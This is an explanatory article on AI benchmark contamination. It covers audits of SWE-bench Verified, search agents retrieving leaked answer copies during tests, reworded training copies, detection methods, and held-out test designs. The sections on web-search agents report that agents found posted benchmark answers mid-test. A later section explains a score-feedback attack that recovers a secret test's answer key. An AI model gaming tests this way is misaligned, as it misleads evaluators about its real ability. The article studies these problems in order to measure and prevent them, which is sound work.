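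OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
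- The other 7 had assorted faults.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no system could legitimately score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had introduced this setting around version 4.1. A system without that knowledge would probably have failed the faulty test, so the test accidentally detected memory.

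The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses, but memory may also have helped with sound tasks, where a remembered repair looks the same as a worked-out one. The effect of contamination could therefore be smaller or larger than 6.2 points.

OpenAI then tested for memory directly by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check for that. The article's examples show that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how much this changed the models' scores.

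OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later reported that the best models' score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memory of the kind found in SWE-bench Verified would not obviously cause such a steep rise on a cleaner benchmark. But models released during those months could have trained on the public tasks, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for faults too.

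### Finding the answers during the test

Han and colleagues, also at Scale AI, ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks and recorded every web page they retrieved. For about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA.

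When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam score is only about half a point (0.034 × 15). That is enough to change the order of two close competitors but not to turn a poor score into a good one.

Web search as a whole had a much larger effect, roughly tripling the score of Perplexity's strongest agent on Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers allowed only pages older than the benchmark, the agents scored lower than with the full web but still well above their scores without search. Pages that old can't discuss the exam, but they may include a source that somebody adapted into a question. Some web pages lack the information the date filter relied on, so the filter may have allowed a few newer pages.

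Wang and colleagues studied this in more detail in 2026, using six sets of medical questions. They used a language model to detect pages that contained both the question and its answer. The shares below are calculated from their counts, and the scores are for Alibaba's agent.

| Questions | Answer found online | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
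| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Leaked answers can't raise a score by more percentage points than the percentage of questions they affect. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, and leaked answers can account for less than one of them. On the 149 exam questions, they can account for at most 2 of the 9 points gained. In one check, the detector missed about a sixth of the leaks, which is too few to change this conclusion. On the other four sets, leaked answers could in principle explain all or nearly all of the gain.

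MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, was the worst affected. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right, and leaving them out lowers the agent's score from about 87% to about 85%. If the agent would otherwise have answered the leaked questions only as accurately as it did without search, the leaks account for about 5 points of the 15-point gain.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation in the agent's score on the Humanity's Last Exam questions at up to 4%. That figure matches the gap between its overall score and its score on questions where its searches turned up no suspicious web address. But their own analysis shows that finding a suspicious address did not reliably help the agent, and the agent found the actual answers to only three of the 149 questions.

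Exposure to benchmark answers can also be common and make almost no difference to the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Reworded copies in the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded copies of test items. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, using a program to find texts with similar meanings and then a language model to judge whether they were copies. They counted a training example as a copy if it set the same task as the test item, set a broader task, or supplied the key idea. Every MBPP item had at least one such copy, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

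The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because flattening a list is a standard exercise that would be hard to leave out when teaching Python. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a copy than harder ones.

The researchers then measured how much copies help. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with reworded versions of 125 items from MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. They tested the models on another 125 MuSR items that had no reworded versions among the added examples. All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on these unseen items after the second run than after the first. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model got worse during the first run.

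The models had not seen those items in either run, so they must have learned how to do MuSR problems rather than remembered the answers. The skill was apparently narrow, because Olmo 3 did no better on a related set of detective stories, but the comparison is weak because it scored close to chance on those. Training on reworded MBPP items, which are Python problems, did carry over to HumanEval, a separate benchmark of short programming tasks, where Olmo 3 rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on reworded logic puzzles barely helped with anything.

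Spiesberger and colleagues describe the amount of MuSR material as realistic, but they found no natural copies of MuSR. They included four copies of each item per 10,000 training examples, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if copies of MuSR's intricate detective stories were as common in training data as copies of MBPP's beginner programming exercises.

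### How researchers detect contamination

The most common method is to look for overlapping text. GPT-3's developers looked for any run of 13 words shared by a test item and the training data, and GPT-4's developers looked for a shared run of 50 characters. Both methods would catch an exact copy of the pen problem but miss "Pencils come in boxes of 12. How many boxes does a teacher need for 150 pupils?" Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters on the reworded MBPP copies they had found, and together the filters removed 0.6%. On the CodeForces copies, which are mostly ordinary text, they used only the five filters not made for code, which together removed 11%. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, online discussions and artificial training examples can also point a model to the answer after a developer has deleted the original question.

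Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) instead describes searching the web for each question together with its answer, then looking for matches in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A match shows that a developer could easily have collected the item, but not that the developer kept it or that it helped the model. Zhang and colleagues mention one family of mathematical models whose published data included a few GSM8K items, and those models did no worse on the new problems.

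A second method is to cut an item off in the middle and ask the model to complete it. If a model continues "A shop sells pens in packs of 12, and a school" with "needs 150 pens", it has probably seen the sentence. Questioning models about SWE-bench tasks was an elaborate version of this method. But a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it, especially if it saw a paraphrase, and it can complete some text it has never seen because the text is easy to guess.

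Zhang and colleagues used a finer measure, the probability that a model assigns to the exact text of the GSM8K items. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps between their scores on old and new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model had the lowest and the highest probabilities, yet similar gaps. Another model had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it on artificial data about individual solution steps, which may have taught it the right reasoning without including the questions.

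The third method compares a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training cutoff. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from contests held before its cutoff and 60% of those from later contests. Memory may explain the difference, but the later contests may also have been harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help settle this. If it does equally well on both groups, difficulty is probably not the reason. The comparison still doesn't detect later problems that closely match older ones, which make the "after" score too high. It is also unreliable if the developer continued training the model on newer material, or if the model can search the web.

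### What recall would predict

In its pure form, the counter-argument holds that models only repeat answers they have stored or found. That makes definite predictions.

| Kind of problem | Pure recall predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old problem with new numbers | The old answer, now wrong | Small drops for most models, negligible for GPT-4o |
| Newly written problem | Near zero | The same score as before, or up to 8 points lower |
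| Contest problem set after training | Near zero | 11 of 12 right at the first attempt in the 2025 programming contest |
| Problem with no known answer | Zero | 2 of 68 Erdős conjectures |

Pure recall doesn't explain the results of any of the four tests. Success on the conjectures was limited, but any success is evidence against pure recall, unless the proof was already in an old paper and had gone unnoticed.

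A weaker form of the claim is much more plausible, in which models store methods instead of answers, find the one that best matches a new question and adapt it. Mirzadeh and colleagues favour something like this, and it would explain the kiwi result. But it is hard to decide how close the match has to be. If dividing a new pair of numbers counts as retrieving a method, then most of what people do in a mathematics exam is retrieval too, and the argument no longer distinguishes models from people.

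The weaker form can still be tested if its supporters say in advance which training examples are close enough to help. Spiesberger and colleagues tried one version by training Olmo 3 on the examples their program rated most similar to the test items, excluding copies. Accuracy hardly changed on the story problems and Python exercises, and it fell from 37% to 23% on the logic puzzles. Similarity of topic was therefore not enough to improve accuracy, at least for a small model. For everyday use, they recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field beside the main one. If a new model improves on the main benchmark but not the second, its developers have probably trained it for the test.

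## Do held-out tests prevent memorisation and lookup?

The obvious way to stop a model from memorising or looking up answers is to keep the test secret until the model has taken it. Statistical theory then limits how misleading the score can be, provided that nothing about the items reached the system beforehand. But developers can learn about secret items from earlier scores, from older material on the web and from the test itself, which often runs on their own computers.

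### What a random sample guarantees

Imagine a bank of a million arithmetic problems like the pen problem. Running a system on all of them would be expensive, so an examiner draws 500 at random and reports the share that the system gets right. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how often such a sample can be badly wrong:

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

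The true accuracy is the share of the whole bank that the system would get right, n is the number of items drawn, and t is the size of the error. An examiner who accepts a 5% risk sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t to get t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 500 items, t is 0.061, so in at least 95% of draws the score is within about 6 percentage points of the true accuracy, for any system and any size of bank. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

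Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for every possible accuracy. For a system that scores about 80%, the usual approximation gives a narrower margin of 3.5 points.

Now suppose 1,000 systems take the same test and the examiner wants all their scores to be accurate at once. She can divide the 5% risk equally, so that each system has a 0.005% chance of a misleading score. The margin becomes √(ln 40,000 / 1,000), or about 10 points. For a million systems it is 13 points. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of systems, so one test can be used for a great many of them.

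All of this holds only if the systems were fixed before the examiner drew the items. A model that had memorised the 500 answers would score 100%, even if it could solve no other problem in the bank. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to that model, because the model depends on the sample.

The guarantee also covers only the bank that the items came from. Few benchmarks are random samples, since their authors write or collect whatever items they can. At best, the margin describes how much a score would change if the same authors made another test in the same way.

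### How scores give away the answers

A developer can learn the answers to a secret test without seeing the questions. Suppose the test has 500 yes-or-no questions and the organiser returns an exact score for every submission. The developer answers "yes" to everything, then changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score rises by 0.2 percentage points, "no" was right. Repeating this for each question reveals all the answers in at most 501 submissions.

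Rounding scores to whole points makes that trick much harder, but it hardly hinders a cleverer one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind. In one version, the developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which leaves nearly all the sets slightly better than chance, with an average score of about 51.8%. Taking the majority answer to each question then raises the score to about 87%. On new questions, this system would score 50%.

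The inequality implies that each of the 1,000 random sets probably scored within 10 points of its true accuracy. The final set is 37 points off because the developer built it using the scores of the others.

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by at least a chosen step, say 5 points. Otherwise the old score stays. The organiser also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the step. In the random-answer attack, the announced score would typically start at 50% and rise once, to 55%, so the developer would learn almost nothing from the other submissions.

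The proof that the Ladder works relies on counting everything the developer could have learned. With steps of 5 points, the announced score can rise at most 20 times, so a developer who makes 1,000 submissions learns only when the rises happened and how big they were. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴¹ such histories. One can list every system the developer might have submitted in any of them and treat that list as fixed in advance. The list is enormous, but the margin depends on the logarithm of its length. Before rounding, the margin is about 7 points with 10,000 test items and about 33 points with 500. The proof therefore guarantees small benchmarks almost no protection, even though the Ladder still defeats this particular attack on them.

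Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a different remedy in *The reusable holdout*, for researchers who have their own training data and want to check their results against held-out data many times. When a researcher asks how accurate a model is, a program calculates its accuracy on both sets of data. If the two figures are close, the program returns the training figure, which the researcher could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. It returns only a limited number of these noisy held-out figures.

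Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 variables, none of which was related to the label the model had to predict. They selected variables that looked useful on both the training data and the held-out data. The resulting model scored over 60% on an ordinary held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

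### How much harm did reuse do?

Most researchers don't attack their own benchmarks, but thousands spent years tuning models on the same few test sets, which might have had a similar effect more slowly.

Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues checked this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran more than 60 existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newest models' lead over the older ones grew slightly. If the drop came from overfitting, in which a system fits the peculiarities of one test instead of the task, that lead should have shrunk, because the newest models came after the most rounds of tuning.

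Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a likely reason in 2020. The new set was supposed to match the old one in how often people agreed that an image showed the named object. But only a few people had judged each image, so some unclear images got in by chance. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

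Roelofs and others then studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and Kaggle ranks them at the end on another part. If they had overfitted to the first part, their scores would have dropped on the second. The researchers found little sign of this, and the worst exceptions were mostly contests with small test sets or with different kinds of data in the two parts.

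One reason may be that models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Answers from a thousand similar models vary far less than a thousand sets of random answers, so the models' scores reveal less about the answer key.

These results are reassuring about repeated scoring, but they are weak evidence about language models. The contestants trained mainly on data that the organisers supplied, which did not include the test answers, whereas a language model trains on much of the web, where the answers may already appear.

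### Keeping the items secret

ARC Prize uses two levels of secrecy for its puzzles. To get a score on the *private* set, contestants submit their whole program, which runs on Kaggle's computers without an internet connection, and only the score is released. Even so, ARC Prize estimated that four contests had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The systems were not all fixed in advance, but even if they had been, Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 systems and 100 puzzles would be 25 points.

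OpenAI and Google won't hand over their leading models, so ARC Prize tests those models on a separate *semi-private* set, sending the full text of each puzzle to the company's servers. The company may promise not to store the text or train on it, and it has good reasons to honour that promise, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

The company doesn't receive the answer key, but an employee could solve most ARC puzzles in a few minutes each. To answer research-level mathematics questions, the company would have to hire experts or wait for a better model. In both cases, the items are most secret the first time one of the company's models is tested on them, and each later test of its models relies more on trust.

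An evaluator can avoid the problem with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. She can run such a model on her own computers, so the developer never sees the test prompts.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to a smaller set of problems from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only in December 2024, after many of the mathematicians had written their problems.

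OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. When GPT-5.2 Pro set its record of 15 solved problems, it solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it did not (50%). Training on the solutions would have produced the opposite pattern. Nobody had matched the two groups for difficulty, so the figures could still hide a small effect from leaked solutions, but they rule out that GPT-5.2 Pro was mainly reproducing solutions that OpenAI had.

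### Using questions with dates

Builders can also publish every problem with its date, so that evaluators can score a model only on problems newer than its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues released in 2024, does this with programming problems from contest websites. Jain and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems published after about the time of its release. GPT-4's results stayed fairly level over the same period, so the drop in the DeepSeek model's score is unlikely to be due to harder problems.

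LiveBench applies the idea to several subjects, with questions based on recent contests, papers and news articles. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT run MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems are public. They found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME, an American contest with short numerical answers. Most models did better on it than their 2025 results would suggest, even allowing for how hard people found each year's contest.

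A recently published problem isn't necessarily new. After the 2025 AIME, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web and found older questions that closely resembled several of the contest's problems. A model could have trained on those questions. A recent date also doesn't stop a model from looking up answers online, because contestants post solutions within hours.

Scores on dated tests are also hard to compare. If one model is tested on problems from the spring and another on those from the autumn, one may score higher only because its problems were easier.

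### What happened in the mathematics contests?

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires contestants to write full proofs for six problems. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, who work on MathArena, tested models on the March 2025 exam within hours of its release. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a few days after the contest, scored about 25%, and every other model scored under 5%.

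| Contest | Date | Results |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO | March 2025 | 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, under 5% for the others |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 31% for the best public model in MathArena's test, 83% for unreleased OpenAI and Google models |
| USAMO | March 2026 | 95% for GPT-5.4, 98% for Claude Mythos Preview |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 before the 2026 contest, earlier in the same month, so the model could not have trained on the problems. Anthropic reported the Mythos result itself and gave a training cutoff before the contest. Language models did part of the marking in 2026, whereas people marked all of the 2025 proofs. A difference in marking strictness might explain a few points, but not 70.

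The models tested on the 2025 USAMO had probably trained on most of the earlier papers, which go back more than fifty years and have published solutions, but they still scored poorly. By 2026 only one more year's paper had been added, so memorising old papers can't explain the rise from 25% to 95%.

With only six problems, Hoeffding's margin of error is 55 percentage points, and it assumes random sampling, which contest committees don't use. The whole series, together with OpenAI's result in the 2025 programming contest, is strong evidence against memorised items. It doesn't rule out heavy practice on olympiad problems, which is also how human contestants prepare.

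### Checking a benchmark after publication

Once a benchmark is public, its builders can't make it secret again, but they can write a new set in the same style and compare models' scores on the two. The new arithmetic problems in GSM1k were an example. In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Jacob Haimes, Cenny Wenner and colleagues call such a set a *retro-holdout* and propose several checks that it matches the original. Neither people nor a classifier should be able to tell the two sets apart, the topics should be equally varied, and models too old to have trained on the original should score equally well on both.

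"Benchmark Inflation" describes a retro-holdout, a new set of questions written to match the public ones, for one category of TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. This method measures how much leaked questions raised scores, which most other checks don't. But writing questions that match well takes a lot of work, and any remaining difference in difficulty will look like contamination, as it nearly did with the new ImageNet images. Testing companies' models on the new set also begins to expose its questions.

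An easier precaution is the *canary string*, a long random code that benchmark builders put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds must have seen it before.

The canary string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions copy the string too. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one, but OpenAI still found that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. A model that can reproduce the string was not necessarily trained on the questions, because the string may have come from a discussion of canary strings in its training data.

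### Do private benchmarks last longer?

In a 2026 study, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the public and private benchmarks in their sample. In slides for the study, they go further and list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation, with "no protective effect" once the general character of the items is known.

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large effect. If about half of the benchmarks in each group were saturated, the standard error of the difference in saturation rates would be about 26 points, and the gap would have to exceed 50 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Even if keeping a benchmark private halved its chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated.

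The study also measured saturation, not memorisation. If several models learn to solve a secret test without seeing its answers, their scores will bunch near the top and the test will be saturated. A secret test can therefore prevent memorisation without lasting longer than a public one.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that models may adapt to a familiar type of test even when they never see its items. That is plausible, but four private benchmarks aren't enough to establish it.

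### Did private tests expose the open models?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has been replacing public tests in its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 it doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40%, partly to stop developers from gaming the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised the weight to 60% in late October. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 when version 5 replaced version 4.3. The site concludes that the new tests removed score gains that had come from optimising for public questions.

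The weights below come from the methodology page of Artificial Analysis.

| Test in version 5 | Weight | Main content | Secret part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long office projects | Tasks |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software | Marking tests |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions | Questions |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | Physics research problems | Answers |
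| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Work across business apps | Tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific computing | None |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical computer tasks | None |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert questions | None |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions on long documents | None |

The wider gap is hard to attribute to secrecy, because most of the change in secrecy did not come between the two versions. Version 4.3 had already raised the private share above 40%, according to an announcement reproduced in the newsletter The Code, so less than 20 points of weight became private while the gap quadrupled.

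The individual results also fit the explanation badly. IT之家 names HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science as the tests with the most glaring gaps, and both are public. On HLE-Diamond, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. On FrontierCode, which has hidden marking tests, an open DeepSeek model scored 28% and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

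Harder tests can widen the gap between models' scores without any contamination. CritPt's hard subset leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved each of them in all five attempts. Suppose two models solve all 30, and one solves 20 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 12. They score 71% and 60% on the full set, a gap of 11 points, but 50% and 30% on the hard subset, a gap of 20 points. Artificial Analysis also removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, which would have a similar effect.

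The 12-point figure also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, although Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights when version 5 appeared. The best models with released weights scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of 26 points.

Some open models may well owe more of their old scores to public questions than closed models do. Comparing scores from version 4.3 and version 5 cannot settle this, because the subjects, difficulty and secrecy of the questions all changed together. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to give the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic.

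### What each design blocks

Several tests in version 5 combine secrecy with rules against lookup. AA-Briefcase runs on computers with no internet access. FrontierCode gives zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution, which suggests that at least some solutions are online. Those solutions could also have been in a model's training data, and a rule against searching doesn't prevent that. A benchmark builder therefore has to consider lookup and memorisation separately.

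| Design | Copies in training data, exact or reworded | Older source of the item | Web search during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret items, model run offline | Blocked | Blocked only if the item is original | Blocked |
| Secret items, model run by its developer | Blocked on the first run, then a matter of trust | Blocked only if the item is original | No posted answer to find, unless an older source is online |
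| Public items, secret answers | Blocked until somebody works out the answers | Blocked only if the item is original | Blocked until somebody posts the answers |
| Dated questions | Blocked for models trained earlier | Not blocked | Blocked only if search is off |
| Retro-holdout | Measured afterwards | Measured afterwards | Measured afterwards if search is on |
| Canary string | Exact copies only, if developers filter them out | Not blocked | Not blocked |

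None of the designs in the table stops developers from training models on tasks of the same kind. Such training helps less on ARC-AGI-3 because its private games differ from its public ones, but only while developers can't guess what the private games are like. Each private game that ARC Prize runs on a company's model gives that company another example of them.

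## Could a test exist that no deep learning system can ever solve?

Keeping a test secret stops a system from memorising the answers, but the system can still learn to do the tasks, as models did with olympiad proofs between 2025 and 2026. A test that deep learning could never solve would need tasks that no neural network can do, however large or well trained. Such a test is easy to write, because computer scientists know of tasks that no machine can do, but people can't solve it either.

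### Tests that everyone fails

Suppose an examiner tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, hides the results and asks a system to guess at least 60% of them correctly. No training data can help, and the system's chance of passing by luck is less than one in a billion, the same as a person's.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another, D, that runs H on D's own code. D would then run for ever if H predicted that it stops, and stop if H predicted that it runs for ever. H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H can't exist.

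People have no general method for this problem either. A short program can check each even number above 2 and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Working out whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove or disprove since 1742.

Cryptography supplies tasks that are possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A secure hash function turns any file into a short code. Computing the code takes a tiny fraction of a second, but with SHA-256, a common hash function, finding a file that produces a given code would take around 10⁷⁷ guesses. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a blog post, gives the similar example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking for the primes back. Anyone can check an answer in a split second by multiplying the two numbers, but even the person who set the problem couldn't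 solve it without a record of the primes. Nobody has proved that these tasks must be hard, but cryptographers assume they are because decades of attempts have failed.

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists more than a dozen limits, including undecidability, the kind Turing found. Turing's result limits human mathematicians as much as computers, so the question is interesting only for tests that people can solve.

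Such a test could exist if human minds did something that no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that they do. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true. The usual objection is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and if the rules describe her own reasoning, she can't be sure of that. The argument also gives a benchmark builder no task that people do reliably and computers don't.

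Any fixed test has a finite answer key, so some network gives exactly those answers, even for the coin tosses, simply by copying the key. "No deep learning system can solve it" should therefore mean that training cannot produce a network that passes without access to the key.

### What a network can represent and what it can learn

The best-known theorem about the power of neural networks is the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. It shows that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of hidden units matches the function to within that margin across the whole range. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small enough to build or that training would find it.

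Training can fail to find a solution even when a small network could compute it. In one puzzle, an examiner secretly picks 50 positions to check in strings of 100 random bits. She labels a string "odd" if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and "even" otherwise. A small network can compute the label, but training works by making small changes that reduce the error, and a network that had found 49 of the 50 positions would still be right only half the time, the same as guessing. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the usual training method gets almost no useful signal from problems like this once the strings are long.

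A patient student who knows some linear algebra can solve the puzzle from little more than 100 labelled strings, because each string gives her one equation about the secret positions. A plain network trained directly on the labelled strings practically can't solve it. But a language model that can run code only has to recognise the puzzle and write a short program to solve the equations, so a deep learning system can solve it under the broad definition, which includes the system's tools.

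The same reasoning applies to any test that some ordinary program can solve. A system that can run programs could run that program, but whether it would find it is an open question.

### Answering at once or in steps

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that process the whole input together in a fixed number of layers. This makes some simple tasks awkward. Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1, and somebody swaps the cups in pairs:

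| Positions swapped | Ball is now in position |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |

Given a list of swaps between cups, anyone can find the ball by following it one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't write down where the ball is after each swap, and it has the same number of layers for five swaps as for five million. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that such a transformer, if its numbers have realistic precision, can do no more in one pass than a circuit of fixed depth. Theorists strongly suspect, but haven't proved, that no circuit of that kind can track the ball through arbitrarily long lists of swaps.

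This limit may not matter much at ordinary lengths. A network could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and repeat until one result is left. For 1,000 swaps, this would take only ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a network with 80 layers could in theory handle 2⁴⁰ swaps, or about a trillion. But training may never produce a network that uses this method.

Writing out the steps removes the limit. Once the model has written "the ball is in position 5", it needs only that sentence and the next swap to continue. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that which problems a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows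 as a fixed power of that length. These problems include sorting, route-finding and most other routine computing tasks.

So a builder can't rely on a network's shallow computation to make a test unsolvable for reasoning models, which routinely write out their steps. But like the universal approximation theorem, this theorem only shows that a suitable network exists.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

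People sometimes quote David Wolpert's 1996 theorem about learning as proof that no general learner is possible. Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible patterns, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. For example, suppose mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds, and a forager knows whether each of six kinds is poisonous. Each of the other two could be safe or poisonous, which leaves four possibilities. If those are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one of the two kinds right on average.

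The average includes a vast number of patterns with no order, and a forager does as badly on those as a network does. Real mushrooms are easier to learn about because kinds that look alike are often related, so a learner that expects this will do better. Researchers call such a built-in expectation an *inductive bias*. The networks that could handle ImageNet's photographs had one, since they were designed on the assumption that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right.

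Using the theorem to prove that an unsolvable test exists would require showing that people's biases suit some real task and that no network could ever have biases that suit it, and the theorem doesn't address either claim.

### A claimed proof that human-like behaviour can't be learned

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make the most direct attempt at an impossibility proof. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They claim to prove that nobody can find one by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

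They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with what people do in them. The data have no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

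Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n increases, but not too fast. Ingenia doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

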